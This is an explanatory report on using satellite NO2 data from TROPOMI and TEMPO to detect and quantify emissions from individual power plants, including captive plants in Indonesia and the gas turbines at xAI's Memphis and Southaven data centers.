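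If a single pass has a random error of 50 percent, averaging 25 passes would reduce that error to 10 percent. Combined with the fixed 10 percent error, the total would be 14 percent. Averaging 100 passes would reduce the total only to 11 percent. Gauld and colleagues brought the random error in their long-term figure for Southaven below 20 percent by averaging, but only calibration could correct their method's 44 percent shortfall.

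TEMPO takes hourly images and could provide 65 views within a week of clear weather. But images taken an hour apart share much of the same background and the same errors in the wind forecast, so twelve views in one day provide less information than twelve views on different days. After calibration, Gauld and colleagues' two-week averages still scattered around the stack readings by 213 kg/h. One such average could not reliably reveal a plant emitting 100 kg/h, and they judged that their analysis would not detect emissions of 47 kg/h.

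### Why the catalog omits plants above its own limit

Beirle and colleagues searched the averaged map for peaks, without starting from a list of power plants. Their software finds the highest peak, classifies it, erases the positive values around it and moves on to the next, up to 50,000 times. To count as a point source, a peak must be about the size a single stack would appear at TROPOMI's resolution. It must also have no strongly negative patch within 30 km, because errors in the wind data tend to produce a false source and a false sink side by side.

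This search produced 2,475 candidates. The team kept a candidate only if it passed four further tests:

- Its estimated emission rate was above the limit for its type of ground.
- The statistical error in adding up the emissions around it was below 30 percent.
- The correction for hills supplied less than half of the estimated emissions.
- At least six separate months had emissions above the limit, each with an error below 30 percent.

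Only 1,139 candidates passed, fewer than half. The six-month test is meant to remove events such as large forest fires, which can release enough NOx in a few weeks to leave a peak on a map averaged over years. It also removes any plant that has been running for less than six months. Plants with weak but steady emissions can fail too, because a monthly average contains few images and its error often exceeds 30 percent.

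New plants are also harder to detect because the catalog averages 43 months of data. A plant that emitted 1,000 kg/h for only the last six months would average about 140 kg/h, far below the usual detection limit. The Navajo coal plant, one of the largest American emitters until it closed, ranks only 890th because it emitted for only part of the period. A plant that runs only for the evening peak could be missing from the catalog, since TROPOMI passes in the early afternoon.

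The map has gaps because the team left out areas with usable data less than 10 percent of the time. The method also needs valid measurements in the pixels surrounding each pixel, so scattered cloud removes more of the map than it covers. There were gaps along desert coasts such as the Persian Gulf, where a coarse map of surface brightness caused errors in the cloud software. These gaps matter because the 110 kg/h limit should apply in deserts, though the team expected a later version of the TROPOMI data to improve coverage there.

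The catalog omits 38 US power plants whose reported emissions were above 0.11 kg per second. Of these, 36 had left a peak on the map that the software picked out as a candidate. The software correctly classified 26 of them as point sources, but they then failed the strict significance tests for inclusion in the catalog.

A worldwide search needs strict rules because it tests so many places. If an analyst tested 50,000 empty places and accepted any signal of more than twice the random error, noise would produce more than a thousand false sources. Testing a single known site at the same threshold would carry only about a 1 in 44 chance of a false alarm. Beirle and colleagues point out that they could calculate emissions for any known location, including the plants they rejected. A developer's permit application or a satellite photograph of a row of turbines would supply the location, so the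 catalog's limit is probably too high for a captive plant that an analyst already suspects.

### Ships and Siberian compressor stations

TROPOMI has detected sources emitting well below 400 kg/h where the surroundings were clean. Ships are especially hard to detect because they move, so a ship's plume can't be averaged over months at one place. *Supervised segmentation of NO2 plumes from individual ships using TROPOMI satellite data* (Kurchaba, van Vliet and colleagues, 2022) uses 68 days of data from April to December 2019 for a busy shipping lane between Crete and the coasts of Libya and Egypt, chosen for its sunny weather and low background.

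The team used ships' radio broadcasts of their positions to trace each ship's course over the two hours before the satellite passed, then shifted the course by the wind to predict where the exhaust should be. They applied a filter that strengthens clusters of pixels with high NO2 and suppresses isolated ones. They labelled pixels by hand as plume or not plume and trained machine-learning models to do the same. The amount of NO2 in the resulting plumes had a correlation of 0.834 with a theoretical index of each ship's emissions.

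Kurchaba and colleagues do not measure emission rates in kilograms an hour, but engine rules allow a rough estimate. The international limit for slow-turning engines on ships built since 2011 is 14.4 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, so a large container ship running at 30 MW could emit about 430 kg/h. If that ship travels at 14 knots across a wind of 5 metres per second, it spreads its exhaust through about 32 km of air each hour, compared with 18 km for a fixed stack. Its plume would therefore be about as dense as that of a power plant emitting 250 kg/h.

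That is less than Huang and Wang's 400 kg/h, but the conditions were favourable. The team excluded ships slower than 14 knots, whose plumes are harder to see. The dark sea makes TROPOMI less sensitive to gas near the surface, and clean air, clear skies and known ship positions had to compensate for this. Even so, the team describes the signal-to-noise ratio as extremely low.

The closest match to a small captive plant comes from western Siberia, where compressor stations push gas along the pipeline from the Urengoy field towards Europe. Such stations typically run on gas turbines. In ESA's *Connecting the dots* (2019), researchers at KNMI describe a string of NO2 spots in a remote area. They compared the spots with pipeline maps and Google Earth images and found a compressor station at each one. They estimated typical emissions of 10 to 30 tonnes of nitrogen a month. Converted to the mass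 of NO2, that is about 45 to 135 kg/h, a range that includes Beirle's limit for ideal conditions.

Bright snow became an advantage for detection once KNMI's software could distinguish it from cloud. *Connecting the dots* (van der A, de Laat and colleagues, 2020) reports that measurements over snow were four times as precise as nearly any other TROPOMI data, and that the new technique added 23 percent more observations over the year. By the formula for N, a fourfold gain in precision cuts the number of images needed by a factor of sixteen, so a 100 kg/h source that needs sixteen passes in very clean air would need only one over snow, if the background were equally steady.

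No stack readings were available to check the Siberian figures, so the true emissions could differ considerably from 45 to 135 kg/h. Van der A's team also found that the stations emitted at least ten times as much as reported for compressor stations in North America, and suggested that looser environmental rules might be the reason. A station with North American emissions would release perhaps 5 to 14 kg/h, well below anything these studies detected, even over snow.

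## Can a plume be separated from regional pollution and traced to one plant?

A plume can often be separated from regional pollution and traced to one plant if the plant is a strong emitter and no other strong source lies within about 20 km. When strong sources are closer than that, their plumes merge in the averaged maps, and an analyst needs other records to decide which plant the NO2 came from. High regional pollution is less of an obstacle than uneven pollution, because a smooth layer of NO2 is easy to subtract.

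### Where the background comes from

In *Global NO2 Changes Between 2019 and 2024 as Observed by TROPOMI*, Huber, Kerr and colleagues attribute about 45 percent of global NOx emissions to fossil fuels. Much of the rest comes from soils, fires and lightning. Microbes in soil release NO, especially after farmers add fertiliser or rain wets dry ground. Huber and colleagues found a slight rise in rural NO2 over the central and western United States, but they don't know whether rural emissions grew or the gas now lasts longer in cleaner air.

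Most NO2 in cities comes from vehicles, heating, industry and power plants, and emissions follow the working week. In *Global seasonal urban, industrial, and background NO2 estimated from TROPOMI satellite observations*, Fioletov, McLinden and colleagues (2025) found that urban emissions on Sundays (Fridays in some countries) are typically 20 to 50 percent below the workday level, except in China. Background NO2 between cities has no significant weekly pattern, which suggests that it lasts much longer than the NO2 in fresh plumes.

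A compute campus runs all week, so an analyst could look for its plant using only Sunday images. That would discard six-sevenths of the data and make the random error about 2.6 times as large, so it isn't worth doing unless images are plentiful.

Some of the NO2 is several kilometres up. In *High-resolution geostationary satellite observations of free tropospheric NO2 over North America* (2025), Dang, Jacob and colleagues measured it with TEMPO by comparing the NO2 columns above clouds of different heights. A thick cloud hides the air beneath it, so subtracting the column above a high cloud from the column above a low one gives the NO2 in between. From roughly 3 to 9 km up, the average was 13 parts per trillion in winter and 24 in spring and summer, when lightning is the main source.

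That layer holds about 8.5 × 10²⁴ molecules of air per square centimetre, so it contains only 0.11 to 0.20 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 over the same area. The satellite is more sensitive at that height, which increases this NO2's contribution to the measured column. But this NO2 varies more smoothly from place to place than NO2 near the ground, so it mostly raises the measured values for a plume and its surroundings together. It causes more trouble in comparisons between seasons or times of day.

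Oil and gas fields have many small sources, including drilling engines, compressors, processing plants, trucks and flares. *Nitrogen Oxide Emissions from U.S. Oil and Gas Production* (Dix, 2020) compared satellite columns with activity records in three American basins, including the Permian in Texas and New Mexico. Drilling supplied about 80 percent of the oil and gas NOx until activity slumped in 2015. Since then, drilling has contributed about as much as production and flaring combined. Rigs move on when a well is finished, so some of the emissions change location from month to month.

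### Countryside, city and gas field

The table compares average columns with the 0.37 × 10¹⁵ that a plant emitting 100 kg/h would add to TROPOMI's standard column 15 km downwind. The city figures are 2024 averages from Huber and colleagues. Gauld and colleagues measured the Southaven figure before the Colossus 2 turbines started. The countryside and Permian figures are rough values for scale.

| Place | Average column, 10¹⁵ | Plume of a 100 kg/h plant, as a share |
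|---|---|---|
| Clean countryside | About 1 | 37% |
| Permian Basin | About 2 | 18% |
| Southaven, spring and summer | 2.2 | 17% |
| New York | 7.0 | 5% |
| Los Angeles | 7.4 | 5% |
| Mexico City | 11.3 | 3% |
| Tehran | Above 30 | About 1% |

A gas basin is an attractive site for a captive plant because the fuel is close by. Its average NO2 column is much lower than a big city's, but the NO2 is patchy and changes over time. Huber and colleagues found that the Permian column rose by 5.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, while the Bakken field in North Dakota showed no significant change.

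The NO2 column over the Permian basin is also a poor guide to the basin's own emissions. *COVID-19 impact on the oil and gas industry NO2 emissions* (Serrano-Calvo, Veefkind and colleagues, 2023) reports that drilling there fell by 68 percent and production by 13 percent during the lockdown. It found that emissions fell by about 30 percent, but the average column fell by only 4 percent. If nothing else had changed, these two declines would imply that only about an eighth of the column came from the basin's own sources. That fraction is very uncertain because weather and chemistry also differ between years, but a large part of the column evidently did not follow local activity.

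### Subtracting the surrounding air

The simplest correction is to measure the air upwind of a plant, or all around it, and subtract the result. Huber and colleagues do this for cities, using the median column within half a degree (about 55 km north to south) of the city's edge. They call the city's excess over this median the urban enhancement. They can use the median because a few polluted spots in the surroundings barely change it.

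Subtracting the upwind column works for an isolated plant, but it can fail badly on the edge of a city. Suppose the column is 1 × 10¹⁵ over the countryside upwind of the plant and 5 × 10¹⁵ over the suburbs downwind. The subtraction leaves 4 × 10¹⁵, nearly all of it from the suburbs, since the 100 kg/h plant would add less than a tenth of that. Using air from every side as the background helps only if the pollution falls off similarly in each direction, which is unlikely on a coast or beside a motorway.

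### Subtracting an earlier map

An analyst who knows when a plant started can subtract a map of nitrogen dioxide before that date from one after it, as Gauld and colleagues did at Southaven. This removes pollution from roads, suburbs and older factories without having to list them. TROPOMI's record goes back to 2018, so a plant that opens now will usually have several years of earlier data.

This method works only if everything else stays the same or changes in a way the analyst can correct for. In Los Angeles, the column fell by 2.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, or about 0.2 × 10¹⁵ a year at the 2024 level. Two years of that decline would cancel the signal from a new 100 kg/h plant. In the Permian, growth of 5.8 percent a year on a column of about 2 × 10¹⁵ would add 0.12 × 10¹⁵ a year and could make an idle site look active.

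Scaling the old map to match the new upwind columns corrects for changes that affect the whole region equally, but not for local sources such as a drilling rig that has moved nearby or the trucks and diesel generators brought in to build the campus.

### Using the slope instead of the level

The flux divergence method uses how quickly the nitrogen dioxide column changes along the wind direction, which removes a uniform background without needing an earlier map of it. It does not remove emissions from roads and factories around the plant, because these also raise the column locally.

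Suppose a city emits 1 kg of NOx per square kilometre per hour. Within the 15 km radius that Beirle and colleagues use, this adds up to about 710 kg/h, nearly twice the output of a plant emitting 400 kg/h. But the plant's emissions are much more concentrated. If TROPOMI blurs them over 100 square kilometres, they come to 4 kg per square kilometre per hour, four times the city's rate. A plant emitting 100 kg/h would add only 1 kg per square kilometre per hour, the same as the city's rate.

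Finding a large plant in a city is easier than measuring its emissions, because the total for the circle includes traffic emissions. This method also needs averages over long periods, which dilute the signal from a new plant.

### Fitting every known source at once

Another approach is to predict the whole map and adjust the prediction until it fits. Fioletov and colleagues use a model of this kind, which in simplified form is

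column = smooth background + urban emissions + E₁ × plume₁ + E₂ × plume₂ + …

The model varies the smooth background with ground height and distributes urban emissions according to population density. For each listed industrial source, the wind determines the plume's shape on a given day, and the unknown E is the source's emission rate. A regression then finds the rates that best fit all the satellite data together.

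Changes in wind direction help separate the emissions of neighbouring plants. Two plants 30 km apart may have overlapping plumes in a west wind and separate ones in a south wind, so a regression over many days of data can estimate how much each emits. If they are only a few kilometres apart, their plumes have almost the same shape every day, and the regression can't separate their contributions. Algorithms that use this method therefore group close neighbours and estimate one emission rate for the cluster.

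The list of sources also has to be complete and accurate. If a captive plant is missing from it, the regression may assign the plant's NO2 to a listed neighbour or to the city, though a compact patch of NO2 that the model can't explain may still show where to look. Gas fields are especially difficult. *Quantifying NOx Emissions from U.S. Oil and Gas Production Regions* (Dix, Francoeur and colleagues, 2022) notes that common inventories don't describe their NOx emissions well. Its method could estimate annual emissions from production regions to within 50 percent in most cases, but an error of that size for a whole basin could easily exceed the NOx emissions of one well-controlled plant.

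### The power plants of Riyadh

The best-known example is Riyadh, where Beirle's team distinguished individual power plants from the city's pollution in *Pinpointing Nitrogen Oxide Emissions from Space*. The plants burn oil and gas, according to IO+'s *Pinpointing air pollution*, so they are closer to a gas-fired captive plant than most of the plants in the literature, which is dominated by coal. However, the desert setting was unusually favourable.

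Even under a clear desert sky, the automatic search behind the 2023 catalog could isolate only the plants on the outskirts, PP9 and PP10, which are each about 25 km from the city centre. It also found peaks at PP7 and PP8, which are less than 20 km from the centre, but labelled each an area source, meaning a broad patch of emissions, because the city's emissions interfered.

An analyst who already knew where PP7 and PP8 are could look for year-to-year changes there, but would still have to estimate how much of the NO2 comes from the city.

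### When neighbouring sources merge

The catalog's software labels a peak as an area source if more than 45 percent of the pixels within 15 km exceed 30 percent of the peak value. Those pixels cover as much area as a circle about 10 km in radius, which is much wider than the blur around a single stack. A large city can produce a patch this size, and so can several plants within about 10 to 20 km of each other. The software examined the world's 330 strongest peaks first and classed 52 percent of them as point sources and 32 percent as area sources.

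The catalog can also miss a source that is close to a stronger one. After classifying a peak, the software erases the positive values within 15 km of it, which can remove part of the 15 km circle around a later candidate nearby. If more than a quarter of that circle is missing, the software rejects the candidate. If every value around the stronger source was positive, the cut-off is about 19 km, the distance at which the two circles overlap by a quarter.

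This happened to Schwarze Pumpe, a German lignite plant 18 km from the Boxberg plant. Its reported emissions were above the detection limit and the software found its peak, but the overlap was about 28 percent and the software recorded a gap. Niederaußem and Neurath, only 9 km apart, appear as one source. The search radius also affects which plants are separated. The first catalog used 22 km and did not list the nearby Weisweiler plant as a separate source, while the second used 15 km and did.

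These distances are specific to the catalog's method and TROPOMI's pixels. But many likely sites for a captive plant fall within those distances, since developers often build near existing gas plants, pipelines or industrial estates.

### From a peak on the map to a named plant

Beirle and colleagues report that source locations in the first catalog are accurate to about 2 to 3 km. The delay before NO turns into NO2 could shift the apparent source downwind, but they saw no significant shift. This accuracy is enough to pick out an isolated campus, but a circle of 3 km radius covers 28 square kilometres, and an industrial estate of that size might contain a power plant, a steelworks and a cement kiln.

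To suggest what each source might be, the team searched a much larger area, everything within 15 km, or about 700 square kilometres. They looked for cities of more than 100,000 people and for fuel-burning power plants of at least 100 MW in the Global Power Plant Database, a public list. After they restored 45 plants that the latest edition had dropped, their selection contained 4,741 plants, of which 2,291 burned mainly gas.

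| What lies within 15 km | Sources |
|---|---|
| A listed power plant, with or without a city | 643 |
| A city but no listed power plant | 194 |
| Neither | 302 |
| Total | 1,139 |

The matches are much too common to be due to chance. Even if none of the 4,741 circles overlapped, they would cover only about 2.5 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica, yet 56 percent of the sources fall inside them. Among the 100 largest sources, 89 have a listed plant nearby. A match is weaker evidence for any single source, because power plants, factories and cities cluster together. Of those 89 sources, 36 also have a city within 15 km.

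Most of the 302 unmatched sources are probably ordinary industry that the two databases were never meant to include. Beirle and colleagues checked five of them by hand and found links to coal liquefaction, cement, mining and industrial areas. Cement kilns run at more than 1,400 °C, so they produce plenty of thermal NOx without generating electricity. Other unmatched sources could be towns of fewer than 100,000 people, clusters of plants below the 100 MW cut-off, or power plants the database missed.

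An undeclared plant could also be among the 643 sources with a match. If it stood 10 km from a listed power station, the catalog would list their combined emissions under the station's name. The catalog's data also end in November 2021, before the recent rush to build captive plants for AI. To find a newer plant, an analyst would need an up-to-date map, and satellite photographs, permits and local industrial records to check each candidate.

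### Twenty-nine sources in Indonesia

*Mapping the invisible* (Hasan, Gierens and colleagues, Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, August 2026) applied the method to Indonesia, which has many captive plants, and identified 29 large NOx sources. These included eight of the nine sources listed there in the 2023 catalog. By the study's regional counts, 21 sources were new, though its text gives the number as 20.

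Cloud was the main obstacle. In *Quantifying Indonesia’s nitrous oxides (NOx) emissions hotspots using satellite observations* (Gierens, 2026), the team smoothed each satellite image to reduce noise and removed outliers, so that seven usable observations were enough for an average. The smoothing also flattened the peaks, so the catalog's test for area sources no longer worked well. The team instead compared average emissions within 15 km of a candidate with the average in a ring just outside, and rejected the candidate if the ring's average was more than 70 percent of the inner average.

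They also searched seven overlapping periods, from the full 2018 to 2025 record down to the last two years, so that older data would not dilute the signal from a recent plant. They dropped the catalog's requirement of six months with significant emissions. Both changes help the search find new captive plants but could also produce more false detections. The team removed three sources after a manual check.

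Captive plants were certainly among the emitters. All six hotspots that Hasan and colleagues attribute to nickel processing have captive coal power, and several of the other hotspots have captive or dedicated plants too:

| Hotspot | Captive or dedicated power within the hotspot | Main customer |
|---|---|---|
| Morowali Industrial Park | 5,440 MW, coal | Nickel processing |
| Weda Bay | 4,540 MW, coal | Nickel processing |
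| Konawe, near Kendari | 2,370 MW, coal | Nickel processing |
| Obi Island | About 1,930 MW operating, coal | Nickel processing |
| North Morowali | 1,605 MW, coal | Nickel processing |
| Pomalaa | 60 MW, coal | Nickel processing |
| Perawang | 755 MW, coal | Pulp and paper mill |
| Industrial belt east of Jakarta | 864 MW, gas | Industrial estate |

Much of the NOx detected at Pomalaa probably comes from the nickel smelter next to the 60 MW captive power plant, so the detection is unlikely to prove that a satellite can detect such a small plant. A source had to reach the catalog's usual limit of 396 kg/h to stay on the final list. If the power plant alone emitted that much, its rate at full output would be 6.6 kg/MWh, about twice that of an old coal boiler without controls. Hasan and colleagues counted any relevant facility within 15 km as a contributor, which doesn't establish how much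 each one emits.

Gas plants are even harder to isolate. The 864 MW gas plant serves an industrial estate in a belt of factories and boilers, next to one of the largest urban areas in the world. Its emissions are part of an urban hotspot, and the study doesn't estimate them separately. None of the 29 sources is an isolated captive gas plant, which is the case that matters most for a compute campus.

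The emission totals are also uncertain. Hasan and colleagues report 43.5 kilotonnes of NOx for the hotspots in Sulawesi and Maluku, the island groups that contain the nickel hubs. If that is an annual figure, it equals about 5,000 kg/h. Dividing that by roughly 16 GW of captive coal capacity gives only 0.3 kg/MWh, less than half the approximate rate for an American coal plant with some controls, even though the total includes the smelters. Some of the capacity may have been idle or may have opened partway through the averaging period. Gierens also left out the correction for plume height because it didn't noticeably improve the results in the team's tests on American sites with at least 1,000 MW of capacity. Indonesian plants must monitor their stacks continuously, but the readings are not public, so outsiders can't check the estimates against them.

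The timing is better evidence for the link to nickel. Captive coal capacity in the nickel provinces grew from 3 GW in 2019 to 16 GW in 2025, and NO2 rose over coasts that had been remote and had little pollution. The increase was sharpest at Weda Bay, where the hotspot contains 4,540 MW of captive coal power. No large city nearby could explain the increase, but the power plants and smelters expanded over the same period, and the satellite can't separate their emissions.

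## What did satellites show at xAI's power plants in Memphis and Southaven?

Satellites detected NO2 from the gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center. Two teams working independently found that local NO2 had risen by about half, and both traced the rise to the turbines. How much NOx the turbines emit is less certain, because the teams' figures differ by a factor of four. At the older and smaller Colossus 1 in Memphis, the satellite evidence is too weak to show what the turbines added. (xAI is the AI company that Elon Musk founded. SpaceX now owns it, and some sources call it SpaceXAI.)

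### Two analyses of Colossus 1

xAI set up Colossus 1 in a disused factory in South Memphis in 2024. The local utility could offer only 50 MW that August, so the company brought in 35 temporary gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW. Chow (2025), in *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, an investigation for TIME, puts their potential emissions at 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year, based on manufacturers' data. That is about 125 to 205 kg an hour if every turbine runs all year. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 of the turbines were in use, but environmentalists' thermal images showed heat from 33.

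A source of this size is hard to detect in a city. Even at 200 kg/h, the plume would need roughly 65 clear TROPOMI passes to stand out from the random scatter. The site is also near a steel manufacturer and next to the Allen gas plant, owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility.

At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee compared TEMPO and TROPOMI data from before and after June 2024. They removed cloudy scenes and outliers and adjusted for the weather. Average NO2 in South Memphis rose 3 percent. The highest hourly TEMPO value rose 79 percent next to the data center and 9 percent in Boxtown, a neighbourhood about 4 km to the east.

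Researchers at the University of Memphis reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, published in The Conversation. They put the company's figures for the turbines' emissions into an EPA-recommended computer model of how pollution spreads, and calculated that NO2 would stay well below the national standards.

| | University of Tennessee | University of Memphis |
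|---|---|---|
| Evidence on NO2 | TEMPO and TROPOMI columns | A model using company figures, plus two days of ground monitoring in June 2025 |
| Satellite data | NO2 | Fine particles only |
| Date dividing "before" from "after" | June 2024 | 1 September 2024 |
| Main result | Average NO2 up 3%, highest hourly value up 79% beside the site | NO2 well below national standards, no significant change in fine particles |

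The 3 percent rise is too small to attribute to the turbines. The average column at Southaven before its turbines arrived was 2.2 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre, and 3 percent of that is about 0.07 × 10¹⁵. The ordinary downward trend in Los Angeles produces a change that large in about four months. Fu and Sun thought the changes probably reflected both the xAI turbines and heavier use of the Allen plant, and noted that traffic may have contributed. But averaging over a whole district dilutes a narrow plume, so the small rise doesn't show that the turbines were clean.

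The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it compares one hour before June 2024 with one hour afterwards. A spell of still air or a bad retrieval could produce much of the difference. TEMPO's data begin in August 2023, so the earlier period covers ten months at most and includes no June or July. Sun argued that peaks matter more for health than averages, which is reasonable, but a high percentile would have been more reliable than the maximum.

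The University of Memphis result has different limits. A concentration can rise substantially and stay below a legal standard. The satellite comparison covered fine particles, so it can't show whether NO2 rose. The two days of monitoring agreed with the model, but they were too few to detect a change of a few percent, and xAI says it replaced the temporary turbines that summer. Chow reports that Chunrong Jia, who led the modelling, conceded it had "huge uncertainty", especially because it relied on data from xAI.

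These results conflict less than they seem to, because turbines emitting 125 to 205 kg/h could raise the district's average NO2 slightly and cause some hours of high NO2 nearby without exceeding the standards. Neither team reported a plume that moved with the wind, which would have been much stronger evidence that the NO2 came from the turbines.

### A larger plant at Southaven

Colossus 2 is a better test because its power plant is about four times as large and TEMPO had two years of data from before it started. The plant is about 1.6 km south of the Tennessee state line. Trailer-mounted turbines began arriving in August 2025, and a year later the site had about 1,770 MW of capacity, including 1,540 MW without selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Qiang and colleagues report from regulatory records that the turbines without SCR have some emission control because they inject water to cool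 the flame.

Gauld and colleagues first took simple averages of TEMPO's NO2 columns for April to July of 2025 and 2026. The mean within 10 km of the plant rose 50 percent, from 2.2 × 10¹⁵ to 3.3 × 10¹⁵. The highest value rose from 3.2 × 10¹⁵ to 5.3 × 10¹⁵, and its location moved from urban Memphis, northeast of the plant, to the area immediately north of the turbines, which was downwind on average.

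Lighter winds can explain only part of the rise. The average wind fell from 2.5 metres per second in 2025 to 2.1 in 2026. If the column varied inversely with wind speed, this would have raised the peak only to about 3.8 × 10¹⁵. The average wind was even lighter in 2024, at 1.9 metres per second, but that year's peak was 4.0 × 10¹⁵, well below the 2026 value, and was about 10 km from the site.

The neighbouring TVA gas plant can't explain the rise either. Its stack monitors (CEMS) recorded an average of 21 kg/h over the study period and a monthly peak of 25 kg/h in August 2025, four months before Gauld and colleagues detected their first plume.

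### The second study of Colossus 2

In November 2026, Qiang and colleagues confirmed the rise with a different design. They paired each TEMPO scan from 2026 with scans from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025. In each scan, they calculated how much higher the NO2 column was within 5 km of the turbines than over similar land 10 to 20 km away. For April to July, this excess was 1.10 × 10¹⁵ larger in 2026 than in the earlier years (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66). The increase was about 49 percent of the earlier column near the plant. The close match with Gauld's 50 percent is partly luck, since the two teams used different areas and baselines.

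TROPOMI, which has its own orbit and data processing, showed the same change. The excess it measured at the site stayed between 0.05 and 0.21 × 10¹⁵ from 2019 to 2025, then rose by 0.79 × 10¹⁵ in 2026. Qiang and colleagues scored the 2026 change at each of 656 American urban locations relative to that location's normal variation. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location exceeded 1.82. From 2020 to 2025, the highest score at any location was 2.68.

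They also tested several other explanations:

- **Existing pollution on different winds.** When they rotated the images from all three years with the 2026 winds, the difference between downwind and upwind columns grew by 1.51 × 10¹⁵. With the 2024 and 2025 winds, it grew by only 0.06 and 0.25.
- **Construction traffic.** Building work had started by mid-2025, before any turbines arrived, but NO2 near the site did not rise. A large data center under construction in Louisiana showed no detectable rise either.
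- **TVA's plants.** Emissions from the Southaven and Allen plants rose by about 16 and 13 percent. Under the wind conditions at the time, the two would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the observed increase.

The increase also grew by 0.16 × 10¹⁵ for each additional 100 MW of turbines without SCR, though the 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.26. Together, these tests make it very hard to attribute the NO2 to anything but the turbines.

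### From the plume to 870 kg an hour

To estimate the emission rate, Gauld and colleagues averaged wind-rotated TEMPO images over half-month periods. They subtracted a background based on images from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived.

Their software accepted a plume only if its NO2 was at least two to three standard deviations above the background noise. The plume also had to begin within 10 km of the plant, cover at least five pixels and lie within 25 degrees of the wind direction. The team then calculated the rate by the cross-sectional flux method.

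The first plume appeared in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg/h. Emissions were much higher from February and peaked in August 2026 at about 1,250 ± 235 kg/h. The average after February was 870 ± 165 kg/h.

Almost half of that average comes from calibration. The method gave 489 kg/h before the team multiplied it by 1.78, a correction factor derived from its seven plants with CEMS. The factor has an uncertainty of 0.14 and ranged from 1.44 to 1.89 at individual plants. The correlation between satellite and stack values was 0.77, so the stack readings account for about 59 percent of the variation in the satellite estimates.

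Gauld and colleagues combine two errors to get the total:

error = √((489 × 0.14)² + 150²) = 165 kg/h

The first term, 68 kg/h, comes from uncertainty in the calibration factor. The second, 150 kg/h, is the standard deviation of the eleven half-month estimates, which includes real changes as the fleet grew. ±165 kg/h is therefore a conservative estimate of the random error in the average.

It does not cover the possibility that the calibration doesn't apply to Southaven. The seven plants are remote, and the team estimated the background there from upwind columns. The calibration therefore didn't test the background method used at Southaven, which relied on a map from before the turbines arrived even though the city was changing. Exhaust from the short stacks of trailer-mounted turbines may also stay lower than the seven plants' exhaust, which would make 870 kg/h too low. If the seven plants'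 plumes used up more ozone than Southaven's, the calibration factor would be too large and 870 kg/h too high.

### What can two weeks of data reveal?

The scatter at the calibration plants was 213 kg/h, so a plant would have to emit about 430 kg/h for its half-month estimate to exceed zero by twice that scatter, and about 640 kg/h for three times.

These thresholds are only a guide. The scatter comes from periods in which plants emitted up to 1,500 kg/h. Some of the error, such as error from a wrong wind speed, grows with the emission rate, so the scatter around a weak source could be smaller.

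The December detection is in this uncertain range, at 2.4 times its error. Qiang and colleagues found only a small increase through March 2026 and calculated that their method could have detected the change by May. The fleet was also still fairly small, with at least 27 turbines and 495 MW of capacity in February 2026, according to a count by Earthjustice, an environmental law group. If December's fleet was no larger than that, the estimated 530 kg/h would imply at least 1.07 kg/MWh even with every turbine at full output. The plume may have been real, but the rate for that half-month is not reliable. The August estimate is much more reliable, at more than five times its error.

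Averaging over longer periods reduces the scatter in the estimates. If errors in different half-months were independent, averaging eleven of them would reduce a scatter of 213 kg/h to 64 kg/h, and the emissions of a plant emitting about 190 kg/h would be about three times the remaining scatter. Reaching the same ratio for a plant emitting 47 kg/h would take 185 half-months, or nearly eight years.

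The 41 permanent turbines planned at Southaven are expected to emit that 47 kg/h, which Gauld and colleagues judged undetectable. Qiang and colleagues put the permanent plant's capacity at about 1,240 MW, so the method that detected the temporary fleet would miss a well-controlled plant of more than a gigawatt.

### How much NOx per megawatt-hour?

Gauld and colleagues inferred an emission rate of 0.93 ± 0.18 kg/MWh for the turbines without SCR by dividing 870 kg/h by 933.5 MW, those turbines' average installed capacity over the period. Because the rate is based on installed capacity, it equals emissions per megawatt-hour generated only if every turbine ran at full output all the time.

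That is unlikely. Gauld and colleagues note that emissions lagged behind the growth in capacity, which suggests much of the fleet was idle or only partly loaded. The table shows how the emission factor depends on average output. The last column uses 216 kg/h, the rate Qiang and colleagues calculated for April to July from the list of turbines.

| Average output of turbines without SCR | Power generated | kg/MWh at 870 kg/h | kg/MWh at 216 kg/h |
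|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of capacity | 934 MW | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 700 MW | 1.24 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 467 MW | 1.86 | 0.46 |

The inventory by Qiang and colleagues implies that turbines without SCR generated about 460 MW on average, close to the bottom row. At that output, emissions of 870 kg/h would mean that water-injected turbines emitted more per megawatt-hour than EPA's average for turbines with no controls (1.45 kg/MWh). This is possible if many of them ran at part load, where water injection works poorly. A rate of 1.86 kg/MWh would be hard to explain if half of the turbines ran near full output and the rest were off.

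### Why do the estimates differ by a factor of four?

Qiang and colleagues calculated their emission rate of 216 kg/h from the turbine models on site, an emission factor for each model, and the share of time that the turbines ran in June 2026. They did not derive a rate from their satellite measurements. They assigned the most common water-injected models an emission factor of 0.36 kg/MWh, which is close to the results of stack tests on two similar machines at another site.

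They checked the inventory against the gas supply by combining scheduled pipeline deliveries from mid-July to September with stack-test emission factors, which gave 181 to 309 kg/h. Other estimates are higher. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reported in July 2026 that xAI's own data would translate to about 4,400 tons of NOx a year. An analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project estimated 5,300 tons from the turbine models visible in aerial images. Both estimates appear to be based on the 59 turbines then on site running all year.

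| Estimate for the temporary fleet | Basis | NOx, kg/h |
|---|---|---|
| Gauld and colleagues, calibrated | TEMPO, March to mid-August 2026 | 870 ± 165 |
| Gauld and colleagues, before calibration | Same images | 489 |
| Environmental Integrity Project, via WPLN | Turbine models, 59 units | About 550 |
| xAI data, via WPLN | Company emission data, 59 units | About 455 |
| Qiang and colleagues, gas supply | Pipeline deliveries, mid-July to September 2026 | 181–309 |
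| Qiang and colleagues, inventory | Turbine list and operating time, April to July 2026 | 216 |

Calibration alone can't explain the gap, because even the uncalibrated satellite estimate is more than twice the inventory's. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, but this makes little difference. TEMPO measures only in daylight, while the inventory covers day and night. Heavier daytime use could therefore explain part of the gap, but a data center's demand is usually too steady for that to account for a factor of four.

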